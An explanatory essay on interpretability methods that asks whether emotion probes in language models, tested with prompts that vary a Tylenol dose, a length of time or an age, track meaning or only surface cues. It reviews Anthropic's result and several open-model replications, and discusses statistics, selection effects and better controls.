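# Do language model probes that respond to dosage, time and age track meaning or only labels?

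## What is a probe, and what would it mean for one to track meaning?

A probe is a simple procedure that turns the internal numbers of a language model into a score for a concept such as fear, truth or grammaticality. Researchers need probes because a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses a very large set of numbers with no names attached. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts that express a concept, finds a pattern in the numbers that goes with those texts, and then looks for the same pattern elsewhere. Finding a pattern this way does not establish that it represents the concept, and much of the methodological writing on probes is about this problem.

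In April 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* described probes for 171 emotion words in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reported that when only the number in the prompt changes, and a user's stated dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" probe reads higher and the "calm" probe reads lower. Anthropic said this added to its confidence that the probes pick up more than surface cues, which are features of the text itself, such as particular words or digits. How far that inference holds depends on what a probe measures and which readings would show that it picks up more than surface cues.

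### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers alter this list one after another. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each activation has 4,608 numbers.

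Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of a layer as two additions. An attention module gathers information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's list separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the result is

activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output.

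The activation at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added on the way.

In the prompt "I took 8,000 mg of Tylenol", neither the list for "8,000" nor the list for "Tylenol" holds any information about the other word before the first layer. Only attention can combine the two. In models of this kind, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the combination can exist only once both words have appeared. This is one reason to take the reading at the end of the prompt, immediately before the model's response, as Anthropic did.

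A probe's accuracy also depends on its layer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, trained probes at every layer of ten models on short descriptions of emotional events. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle; in the smallest model, with 16 layers, it had stopped improving by layer 10. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a simple probe could identify a word's dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of English models. Accuracy fell in deeper layers, though the larger text-generating models kept more of the information. The Anthropic team probed about two-thirds of the way up the model, so at a depth where emotional content is readable and word identity is harder to recover but still present.

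### Building a direction and reading it

The probes in question each consist of a direction: one fixed list of numbers, as long as an activation, that stands for a concept. The recipe is a difference of means. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed it on Gemma 2 27B and spells out the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes many short stories about characters in the grip of each emotion. The researcher runs the stories through the model under study, averages the activations within each story from the 50th token onward (by which point the emotion should be established), and then averages over all the stories for one emotion. From this the researcher subtracts the average over all 171 emotions:

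direction for a concept = average activation for that concept − average activation over all concepts.

Suppose a model represented each token with only three numbers, and its average activations were (4, 2, 5) for stories about feeling afraid, (0, 1, −1) for calm and (−1, 3, −1) for proud. The overall average is (1, 2, 1), and subtracting it from the afraid average gives (3, 0, 4) as the direction for "afraid". The middle number is zero because the afraid stories match the overall average there. The subtraction also removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction.

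The choice of what to subtract changes the result. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, subtract the average for an opposite concept. They treat the pair as defining the direction, because pairing the same concept with a different opposite gives a different list of numbers. Hollowell also follows the Anthropic team in cleaning every direction by removing the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

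To find how far a new activation, (2, 1, 2), extends along the direction (3, 0, 4), we first multiply the two lists position by position and add the results. This gives the dot product, 2×3 + 1×0 + 2×4 = 14. Dividing it by the direction's length, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, gives the projection, 2.8. Dividing the projection by the activation's length, √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, gives the cosine similarity, about 0.93. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two lists and ranges from −1 to 1.

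The projection and the cosine can change independently. If every number in the activation doubles, to (4, 2, 4), the projection doubles to 5.6 and the cosine stays the same. If only the middle number changes, from 1 to 7, the projection stays at 2.8 but the cosine drops to 0.37. A curve of scores against dose can therefore bend for reasons unrelated to fear, and a study that gives both readings is easier to trust than one that gives only one.

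Cosine similarity can also compare two directions. In Gemma, Hollowell found a similarity of 0.987 between the directions for "afraid" and "scared", and 0.933 between those for "afraid" and "terrified", so a direction's name refers to a group of similar emotions more than a single one.

Subtracting the overall average also makes the directions add up to zero, however many concepts there are. In the toy example, the three directions are (3, 0, 4), (−1, −1, −2) and (−2, 1, −2). The dot products of any activation with all the directions then add up to zero too, so one can rise only if at least one other falls. A rise for "afraid" and a fall for "calm" therefore count as somewhat less than two independent findings, but more than one, because with 171 emotions almost any of the others could have fallen instead.

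### Label attachment and structured meaning

The stories used to derive the emotion directions avoid naming their emotion. Hollowell read 300 of the 205,200 stories written for the replication, judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and found none that contained its own label. Each of 100 topics also appears under every emotion, which keeps the "afraid" direction from simply reflecting a setting such as a hospital. But stories about frightened characters still mention things like racing hearts and locked doors, and the average over those stories will include whatever these words contribute.

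Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a probe can be highly accurate and still respond to something other than the property of interest. Let T be 1 when a text has that property and 0 when it does not, and let N be 1 or 0 for another property that tends to accompany it. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N gives 1 or 1.5 to texts that have the property of interest and 0 or 0.5 to texts that lack it. It ranks every text with the property above every text without it, just as a probe whose score is T would, but its score also changes whenever N changes.

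Klein then measured how much this matters in practice by testing probes meant to score service on restaurant reviews in which an editor had changed only the opinion of the food. When good food and good service went together in the training data, the edit moved the service score in one of the two models by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews, among probes statistically as accurate as the best. When the training data lacked this correlation, the shift was between 2 and 28 per cent for the most accurate probes. These were trained probes on models of modest size, so the percentages do not carry over to Claude, but the method does. It consists of keeping the property of interest fixed, changing something else in the text, and checking whether the score moves.

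For an emotion probe and a prompt with a number in it, two hypotheses need separating.

*Label attachment* means that the probe responds to items in the text that are associated with the label, regardless of what the text as a whole says. In the simplest version, the probe's score is the sum of separate contributions from each item. "Tylenol" adds a little, "took" adds almost nothing, and "8,000" adds whatever large numerals usually add.

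A probe tracks *structured meaning* if its score varies by degree and depends on how the number, its unit and the situation combine. An "afraid" probe's score would follow something like how much danger the user is in, which nobody can work out from the number alone.

If a probe's score is a sum of separate contributions, replacing 500 with 8,000 changes it by the same amount in every sentence. If the score tracks the danger described, the same replacement may raise it in one sentence and lower it in another. Four predictions follow if the probe tracks structured meaning.

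If a probe tracks meaning, its reading should change by degree. In "I just took {500 / 2,000 / 8,000 / 16,000} mg of Tylenol", the "afraid" reading should rise with the dose, most steeply where the dose becomes dangerous. If the probe is simply attached to labels, the reading should stay flat or jump at any numeral that often appears in alarming text. This prediction separates the hypotheses least well, because a probe that only responded to large numerals would also produce a rising curve.

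If a probe tracks meaning, the direction in which its reading changes with the number should reverse when a larger number is better. The situation in "We have had no drinking water for {1 / 2 / 4} days" gets worse as the number grows, while the one in "We have drinking water left for {1 / 2 / 4} days" gets better. The two sentences use the same numbers and unit, and nearly the same other words. A reading that only adds up separate contributions from each word and number can be higher for one sentence than the other at every number, but it cannot rise with the number in one and fall in the other.

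If a probe tracks meaning, converting the unit should not change its reading. "I just took {8,000 mg / 8 g} of Tylenol" describes the same dose in two ways. A probe that responds to large numerals would give a much lower reading for 8 g than for 8,000 mg. It would also give about the same reading for 8 mg as for 8 g, while a probe that tracks danger would give different readings for those two doses.

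The reading of a probe that tracks meaning should also change when another fact alters what the number implies. In "I took 8,000 mg of Tylenol over the last eight {minutes / days}", the dose stays the same, but one neutral word determines whether the user needs an ambulance or has taken an ordinary gram a day. The "afraid" probe should read high for minutes and low for days. If it tracks only labels, the two readings should be almost the same, unless "minutes" is the more alarming word in general, which one can check by putting both words into harmless sentences.

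A probe may well fall somewhere between tracking only labels and tracking structured meaning. It might respond to "8,000 mg" and "Tylenol" occurring together because accounts of overdoses pair them. It would then pass the test of degree but miss that the dose is spread over eight days. Or it might handle medicines correctly but fail on drinking water. A failure may also come from the model rather than the probe. If a model cannot convert grams to milligrams, no probe of its activations can be expected to give the same reading for equal doses in the two units, so it makes sense to ask the model about the dose before attributing the failure to the probe.

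Whether a probe tracks meaning or only labels, its response does not imply that the model feels or experiences anything. A probe that passed every test would show that the model holds information about how frightening a situation is, but a hospital triage form can also contain that information without feeling anything. Anthropic gives the same caveat about its own results.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

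Even a probe that tracks the situation accurately may be reading information that the model doesn't use when it writes. This is partly because the probe may have learned the task itself, for example by memorising which answer goes with which word, instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them given enough examples. A difference of means has much less room to memorise because it uses only averages, but those averages can still encode word identity. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, guard against this by subtracting the average activation for each token from that token's activations before computing the direction.

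*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a model may never use the information a probe finds in it. Researchers fit the probe after training the model, and the probe has no connection with the task the model was trained to do, so its success shows only that the activations correlate with some property. Belinkov describes experiments that changed the activations, with mixed results. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, and found that this could have little effect on the model's performance even when a probe could read the property easily. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust the activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement.

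## What did the dosage, time and age experiment do, and has it been reproduced?

The numerical test changes one quantity in a prompt, such as a dose of Tylenol, a length of time or an age, and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Researchers outside Anthropic have run versions of the test on open models at least twice. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Scherbakov and colleagues tried four prompts on three models of similar size. Both reported success, but their results are weaker than they first appear, because Hong's scores are mislabeled and Scherbakov and colleagues chose which directions to plot by how strongly the directions responded.

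### How Anthropic built and read the directions

Each of Anthropic's emotion directions comes from 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. Averaging over many stories makes a direction reproducible. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this effect with directions that separate a concept from its opposite. When they built the same direction twice from different sets of stories, each with eight for the concept and eight for its opposite, the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and passed 0.99 with 500. The eight-story directions already sorted most unseen stories correctly, so a probe can classify text like its training stories accurately even if its direction differs from the one that more data would give.

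As Hollowell recounts, the Anthropic team found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence readings along the raw directions, the ones that come straight from the difference of means. To remove such influences, it ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. It kept enough of these components to account for half the variation among the neutral activations, and subtracted from every emotion direction the part that lay along them:

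clean direction = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

Here v is the raw direction, u₁, u₂ and so on are the neutral components, each scaled to length 1, and · is the dot product. Suppose the raw direction for "afraid" is (3, 0, 4), and the neutral activations differ almost entirely in their third number. The team would then keep one component, (0, 0, 1). Its dot product with the raw direction is 4, so subtracting 4 × (0, 0, 1) leaves the clean direction (3, 0, 0). Changes in the third number of an activation then no longer affect the projection.

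Cleaning removes only what varies in the neutral texts. Anthropic published the prompt for its neutral dialogues but not the dialogues themselves, so Hollowell generated 500 new ones from that prompt, while Hong used 200 factual question-and-answer exchanges. In Gemma 2 27B, cleaning removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion directions. Such dialogues may rarely differ in the size of their numbers. If so, any part of the "afraid" direction that responds to large numbers would survive the cleaning.

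Readings also depend on the token at which they are taken. Hollowell reports that the Anthropic team, in studying how readings respond to different scenarios, found a correlation of 0.87 at the start of the assistant's turn but only 0.59 at the last token of the user's message. Anthropic describes the emotion directions as mostly "local", meaning that they encode the emotional content relevant to the current or upcoming output. A high "afraid" reading just before the reply may therefore reflect the coming alarmed reply as much as the message.

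### The Tylenol prompts and the argument from them

Before the tests with numbers, Anthropic ran the directions over a large, varied set of documents and confirmed that each gave its highest readings on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Such passages tend to contain emotional words, so this check could not show that the directions respond to anything else. Hollowell's results for Gemma make it unlikely that the directions simply detect the emotion's name. In documents that contained the name, the highest reading fell on it only 6.1 per cent of the time. Other words nearby, such as "trembling" or "screamed", could still have produced the high readings.

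The Tylenol prompts address that possibility by keeping the words fixed while the dose changes. A user tells Claude they have taken a dose and asks for advice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose increased from 500 to 16,000 mg. The lowest dose is one ordinary tablet, and the highest is four times the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day.

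The readings changed little in absolute terms. Hong puts the cosine similarities in Anthropic's plots of the numerical prompts at roughly −0.08 to 0.08. Small values are normal for vectors as long as a language model's activations. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of Claude's activations, so nobody outside the company can make the same calculation for Claude.

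Anthropic argues from this result that the probe must respond to something besides emotional wording. The prompts differ only in one number, which is not emotional wording, so a probe that responded only to emotional wording would give the same reading for all of them, but the readings differ.

In the wording that Scherbakov and colleagues attribute to Anthropic, the prompt begins "I feel really great right now", and the user then reports a dose, says that all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The user sounds equally cheerful at every dose. If anything, the emotional words should keep the "afraid" reading low, so they cannot explain why it rises.

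This reasoning rules out emotional wording, topic, tone and sentence construction, since none of these change. Only the digits change, but they are a surface cue too. A probe that read higher for any large number would pass the Tylenol test, so Anthropic's conclusion about surface cues, taken literally, also requires evidence from templates in which a larger number is good news.

### Hong's reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B

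Hong followed the recipe on the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained for conversation, using the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. The readings came from layer 21 of 32, again about two-thirds of the way up. Hong generated the stories on the same two graphics cards that ran Llama, which suggests that Llama wrote them, as Claude wrote the stories for Anthropic's directions.

The resulting directions worked fairly well on text without numbers. Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that each imply an emotion without naming it, such as a daughter's first steps for "happy". For each scenario, Hong compared the readings of the directions for all 12 emotions. The intended emotion had the highest reading in nine scenarios. Its average rank was 1.33, so it must have come second or third in the other three.

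For the numerical test, Hong varied the number in six templates and recorded readings for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" at each value, giving 24 combinations of template and emotion. Hong quotes one template, "I just took [X] mg of Tylenol for my back pain", with doses from 500 to 8,000 mg, and expected "afraid" to rise. Another template varies the number of hours without food or drink, and "afraid" also rose with that number. The other four, including the one on age, appear only as panels in a figure. Hong does not give their wording or the expected direction of each reading in the text.

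The missing expectations matter because half of the 24 combinations involve "happy" or "sad". A huge dose of Tylenol is plainly more frightening than a small one, but whether a "sad" probe should respond to it, or how strongly, is less obvious. A score for correct directions depends on someone's decisions about which direction is correct for each combination. Hong does not mention whether those decisions came before or after the first look at the curves.

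To score a combination, Hong computed the Spearman rank correlation between the numbers in the prompt and the readings. This statistic replaces each value by its rank and measures how well the two orders agree. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of prompts and d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks. It equals 1 if the reading rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. If five doses produce a steady rise except that two neighbouring readings have swapped places, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The size of the changes plays no part, so a minute but steady drift scores as high as a steep climb.

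The correlation had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 combinations, and its absolute value exceeded 0.7 in 20. For a pass, Hong required 17 with the expected sign and 12 above 0.7. An earlier, smaller trial tested seven combinations, and the correlation had the expected sign in six.

The count of 20 ignores sign, so it includes strong trends in the wrong direction. Five combinations had the wrong sign, but only four had an absolute correlation of 0.7 or less, so at least one had a strong trend in the wrong direction. Between 15 and 19 combinations had a strong trend in the expected direction. Hong does not identify the five failures. They would hardly matter if they were all "sad" readings on prompts where sadness has no clear place, but an "afraid" reading that rose as a situation became safer would be strong evidence against the idea that the probe tracks meaning.

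Hong also labels the scores cosine similarities and correctly defines a cosine similarity as a number between −1 and 1, but the plotted scores run from about −1.5 to 2.0, so they must be something else. Hong attributes the wide range to the size of Llama's activations, which has no effect on a cosine similarity. That explanation would make sense if the scores were projections. They could also be z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is from an average. According to the report's revision history, a round of corrections changed the colour bar of another figure, a heatmap of the 12 scenarios, from z-scores to cosine similarities.

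Using projections instead of cosine similarities could change the rank correlations, even though these depend only on order. Dividing every score by the same positive constant would leave all 24 correlations unchanged, but a cosine similarity divides each projection by the length of that prompt's activation, which may itself vary with the number. Suppose that between a low dose and a high one the projection rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while the length of the activation grows from 10 to 15. The cosine similarity then falls from 0.10 to 0.08. With cosine similarities, some of the 19 expected trends could disappear, and some of the five failures could show the expected trend. Anthropic reported cosine similarities, so the counts for Llama may describe a different measurement from the one they are meant to reproduce. In an accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026), Hong promised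 to release the code and data, which would let others check this quickly.

It is also unclear which token Hong took the reading from. Hong used the last token of the prompt but did not specify whether the prompt was in Llama's chat format. If it was, the last token could be the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Otherwise, it would be the end of the user's sentence, where Anthropic's own correlations were weaker.

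The choice of Llama 3.1 8B also favoured a positive result. Hong first tried several models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 30 emotions and 50 stories for each, and selected this one because it passed the most checks, seven out of eleven. Two of the eleven checks came from the numerical test. The full run could still have failed, since it used many more stories and new combinations, but its results describe the most promising candidate rather than a typical small model.

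### A version with three medicines and a step count

Scherbakov and colleagues ran their test on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They presented each prompt as a user's message and took the cosine similarity at its final token, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They varied the amount of Tylenol and of two other medicines and, as a control, the number of steps walked.

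| Quantity in the prompt | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1,000 to 9,000 mg | 9 |
| Cough syrup | 100 to 900 ml | 9 |
| Ibuprofen | 100 to 19,200 mg | 14 |
| Steps walked | 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 |

The control is a good one because the steps prompt has the same cheerful opening and the same nine numbers as the Tylenol prompt, but walking 9,000 steps is harmless. If a direction responds to the danger of an overdose, activation along it should rise with the Tylenol dose and stay level as the number of steps increases.

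The researchers did not choose an "afraid" direction in advance, however. They had 1,036 directions and gave every one of them a score:

score = (change for Tylenol + change for ibuprofen + change for cough syrup) / 3 − change for steps.

Each change is the cosine similarity at the largest amount minus the cosine similarity at the smallest. Scherbakov and colleagues plotted the similarities for the two highest-scoring directions in each model, alongside one random direction. In all three models, similarity to the chosen directions rose with the amount of medicine and hardly changed with the number of steps, while similarity to the random direction stayed near zero. They concluded that they had reproduced the Tylenol result and extended it to two more substances.

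Much of this pattern follows from the way they chose the directions. The score rewards a large rise for medicines and a small one for steps, so the selected directions were bound to show roughly this pattern. Even if all 1,036 scores were independent noise around zero, the highest would typically be more than three standard deviations above zero. Many of the directions resemble one another, so the highest score expected by chance is somewhat lower, but the best two of 1,036 random directions would still have been a better comparison than a single random direction.

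This objection does not undermine all of the evidence. The selection used only the smallest and largest amounts, so it did not force the readings at the amounts in between to rise as well. It is reasonable to believe that each model has at least some directions that respond much more to amounts of medicine than to numbers of steps. It is unclear whether the direction for fear is among them, but the team could easily have checked, since its collection includes a pair for calm and fear. A plot of that pair alone, chosen before anyone had looked at the doses, would have been a much closer repeat of Anthropic's experiment.

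### Replications without a numerical test

Other replications copied the recipe but not this experiment. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant, and left out the analyses that concern an assistant's replies. Hollowell did try a related test with 12 written scenarios, but the intended emotion did not have the highest raw projection in any of them. Each direction had its own baseline, so some directions gave high values for every scenario. Subtracting each direction's average over the scenarios put the intended emotion among the top 15 every time, but Hollowell introduced this correction after the failure and treats the improvement as only suggestive. One advantage of varying a number within a fixed prompt is that a constant baseline would not change the slope of a direction's dose curve, because it shifts every point equally.

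*Gemotions*, an open project on Google's Gemma 4 31B, used 171,000 stories written by another Google model to extract directions at 11 layers, then tested them on ordinary documents and in steering. Its list of completed steps includes no numerical test, but Dejan AI's write-up of the project, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, describes it as a replication of the full study. Hollowell and the *Gemotions* project have both published their directions, so anyone who wanted to run the numerical test could use those. They would still need to write a few dozen prompts and record, before running them, whether each reading should rise or fall.

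## How much does a steady rise across a handful of numbers prove?

Hong counted 20 of the 24 combinations of template and emotion as strong because the rank correlation between number and reading was above 0.7 or below −0.7. A direction made of random numbers could easily produce a correlation of that size. Checking whether the reading rises or falls as expected is more informative, though the 24 combinations provide fewer than 24 independent tests.

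### Why a meaningless direction can correlate perfectly

Suppose that the activation moves along a straight line as the number in the prompt, X, grows:

h(X) = h₀ + g(X)d.

Here h₀ is a fixed starting point, d is the direction of the movement, and g(X) is any quantity that grows whenever X does, evenly or not. The dot product of the activation with a probe direction v is then

v·h(X) = v·h₀ + g(X)(v·d).

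Both v·h₀ and v·d are constants, so the reading rises at every step if v·d is positive, giving a rank correlation with X of exactly 1, and falls at every step if v·d is negative, giving −1. The only exception is when v is exactly perpendicular to d, which almost never happens with a random direction.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 2) at 500 mg, and that three successively larger numerals add (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 4, 4) to it for some reason unrelated to danger. The table gives each activation's dot products with the invented directions for "afraid" and "calm" and with two directions of arbitrary numbers.

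| Dose | Activation | "Afraid" (3, 0, 4) | "Calm" (−1, −1, −2) | Arbitrary (1, −3, 1) | Arbitrary (−5, 4, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | (2, 1, 2) | 14 | −7 | 1 | −8 |
| 2,000 mg | (2, 2, 3) | 18 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| 8,000 mg | (2, 3, 4) | 22 | −13 | −3 | −2 |
| 16,000 mg | (2, 5, 6) | 30 | −19 | −7 | 4 |

"Afraid" rises and "calm" falls, as in Claude, and all four correlations are 1 or −1. In every column, the last step is twice as large as each of the first two, so a curve that steepened at dangerous doses would not distinguish the "afraid" direction from the others either.

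In a real model, d might well be related to fear, but the correlation would be perfect either way. The size of the change is more informative, because it depends on how closely v lines up with d. In a model of Llama's size, a random direction of length 1 typically captures only about 1/64 of the movement. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to d captures about 19 times as much, yet both have the same rank correlation.

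Anthropic reported cosine similarities, which complicate this a little. As the activation moves along a line, its cosine with any fixed direction either moves one way throughout or reverses once. The chance that the cosine with a random direction reverses within the range tested is the angle through which the activation swings, divided by 180°. For a swing of 10°, that chance is 1 in 18, so 17 in 18 random directions would still have a perfect correlation. In the invented example, the swing is about 30°, and the cosine for "calm" falls and then rises. The cosine for "afraid" falls steadily from 0.93 to 0.74, even though its dot product more than doubles.

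In real models, activations probably swing through only a small angle when nothing but a number in the prompt changes. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared activations for unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday" and "Paris is the capital of France", in twelve small models. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.49 (an angle of about 61°) in a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 (about 4°) in a version of Gemma 3 1B. Activations for two prompts that differ only in a number should usually be closer together than those for unrelated sentences.

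No real activation follows an exact line, but some models have features that would produce something similar. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what models' numerical self-ratings measure, reports that a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance in Gemma 3's activations. If that coordinate drifted as the number in the prompt grew, the projection onto any direction with a sizeable entry there would drift too.

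Hong's 20 strong correlations rule out the possibility that the readings are in random order. With five doses, 16 of the 120 possible orderings have a rank correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7, so chance would produce about three strong correlations in 24. Llama's activations evidently change in an orderly way as the number grows, but readings along other directions might have shown this just as well.

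The usual significance test for a rank correlation also compares the readings with random orderings, so it can be badly misleading here. For 16 doses in perfect order, it gives a p-value of about one in ten trillion. Yet if the activations moved along a line as the dose increased, almost every direction would pass the test.

### How many coin flips are in 24 signs?

A random direction is as likely to rise with the number as to fall, so it has a one-in-two chance of getting any one sign right. Hong does not give the chance of getting at least 19 of 24 signs right, but if the signs were independent, it would be about 0.003 (55,455 of 16,777,216 possible outcomes).

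However, the four emotions in a template are not independent. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) derived the 171 emotion directions in six Gemma 2 models. In each model, one axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions accounts for 27 to 32 per cent of the variance among these directions. The total variance behaves as if it were spread equally over only seven or eight dimensions. For any situation that gets worse, moving towards the unpleasant end of the axis would tend to raise "afraid" and "sad" and lower "happy" and "calm", which gives all four correct signs at once.

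The probability of Hong's result by chance therefore depends on how closely the readings are tied together.

| Readings that always move together | Independent flips | Chance of at least 19 correct signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.003 |
| "Afraid" with "calm", and "happy" with "sad" | 12 | 0.019 |
| All four in a template | 6 | 0.11 |

If each of the six templates counts as a single coin flip, the probability of even a perfect score by chance is 1/64, or about 0.016. Llama's readings cannot have been completely tied, because 19 of its signs were right, and readings tied in pairs or fours would give an even number. The true probability probably lies between the values for fully tied and fully independent readings. Llama's five wrong signs must involve at least two templates, so at most four of the six can have had all their signs right.

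Jeong avoids a similar mistake when comparing how two models arrange 21 emotions. The 210 similarities between pairs of emotions come from only 21 directions, so Jeong declines to give a p-value in the text, though the figure's heading shows one of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹. Ignoring dependence can also make a test too cautious. Hollowell compared correlations that all used the same 45 emotions and found that treating the correlations as independent overstated the uncertainty about fourfold.

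The templates may not be independent either. If larger numerals push Llama's activations the same way in every prompt, all six templates amount to one coin flip. Suppose the situation gets worse as the number grows in five of the templates and better in the sixth. If the "afraid" reading simply rose with the number every time, and the other three emotions moved to match, 20 signs would be correct, one more than Hong found. If the situation got worse in three templates and better in three, only 12 would be correct. In both templates that Hong describes in words, the situation gets worse as the number grows.

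Templates whose expected trends run in opposite directions are the best answer to the objection that the correlations are easy to get. A probe that tracks the situation should get the sign of nearly every correlation right, while a random direction gets half of them right. Each independent correct sign therefore roughly doubles the odds in favour of tracking over chance, and six multiply the odds by about 64.

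Anthropic also presented the Tylenol prompts as one check among several. It ran the directions over documents, and it found that they predicted the model's preferences and could be used to shift them. If there is already good reason to think that a direction represents fear, its rise with the dose adds modest support. But the other checks did not vary a dose, so they cannot show that danger made this reading rise.

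### A strong correlation with the wrong sign

Hong's steering experiment shows that a strong correlation can mean little. Hong added each of 35 emotion directions to Llama's activations while the model chose between activities, and measured the change in each activity's Elo rating, a score computed from its wins and losses. Anthropic had found that directions whose readings were higher for preferred activities also made activities more attractive when added. In Llama, the correlation between the two effects was −0.962, the opposite of Anthropic's result, and only 3 of the 35 directions changed the ratings as expected.

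Hong counted the correlation as a pass because the threshold ignored its sign, and attributed the reversal to Llama turning strongly against unsafe activities. The one-line argument gives another way to read the 0.962. Hong chose the 35 directions by how strongly their readings correlated with preference, so they probably differ mostly along the axis from unpleasant to pleasant. If they do, their steering effects will fall close to a line, and we should expect a correlation near 1 or −1. The effects were also tiny. Adding the "content" direction lowered ratings by 4.6 points on average, while average ratings for different kinds of activity ranged from 621 to 1,310.

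The sign of a result can also depend on technical choices. In *Don't Ask*, the difference between the two poles of some probes collapsed or reversed sign over whole ranges of layers unless the researchers adjusted for coordinates with very large variance. Hollowell measured how much a model's layers add to its representation of arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Among the base models, the largest model's gain exceeded the smallest's by 0.203 when Hollowell read the smallest at layer 17, but fell short of it by 0.034 when he read the smallest at layer 18. Numerical tests should therefore include readings at several neighbouring layers to show whether the sign persists.

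### Which comparisons would help?

The most direct remedy is to run random directions through the same prompts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made suitable ones by drawing each number in a direction from a normal distribution and scaling the direction to length 1. It repeated this 200 times for each of three random seeds and discarded no direction because of its results. The study then tested whether models could identify where in a text their activations had been altered. When the alteration was a random direction, accuracy was between 0 and 7 per cent, far below the results for directions that stood for concepts, so the size of the alteration could not explain the models' success with those concepts.

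Comparing a result with random directions can also make it look better than it did alone. In the earlier replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that 51.5 per cent of the emotion directions' highest readings fell on numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words such as "the". The figure for 200 random directions was 66.0 per cent.

For numerical templates, the comparison would show how often random directions also have correlations beyond 0.7. If most of them do, Hong's count of 20 is not evidence about emotion. The random directions would also provide a unit for measuring the change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses such a unit, the standard deviation among eight random directions of matching length. After the researchers removed a suspected shortcut, one effect on behaviour shrank to between 1.1 and 2.2 of these units,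 and its uncertainty interval then included zero at every steering strength from 0.5 to 8. A standard deviation estimated from only eight directions is typically off by about 27 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for 200 directions.

Random directions are still easy to beat, because a model's activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and a probe built by averaging real activations is likely to overlap with those far more than a random direction does. Directions for unrelated concepts are a tougher comparison because they are built in a similar way. The collection of 1,036 that Scherbakov and colleagues built includes pairs such as formality and casualness, or safe memory access and memory error. If the reading for formality changes as much with the Tylenol dose as the reading for fear does, the change is poor evidence of fear. Readings for different concepts can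 have different averages and spreads, so the researchers standardise each one against a reference set of texts before comparing them.

Adding templates would help more than adding doses. In Hollowell's comparison of the six Gemma models, resampling the stories barely changed the correlations with human ratings of arousal, but having only 45 rated emotions limited the precision. The number of templates limits the numerical test in the same way. Getting at least 15 correct signs from 20 independent templates would have a probability of 0.021 by chance, almost as low as getting six out of six, and would allow for a few badly chosen prompts.

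Researchers need to record the expected signs before they see the curves. Hollowell did this for the comparison of the six models, and also recorded the smallest changes that would count. Hollowell predicted that the share of variance on the main emotional axis would rise with model size, but among the base models it fell from 31.6 to 26.7 per cent. Because the prediction was on record, Hollowell could not present the fall as the expected result. If researchers did the same in a numerical test, they would also have to settle doubtful cases, such as the "sad" readings, before scoring them.

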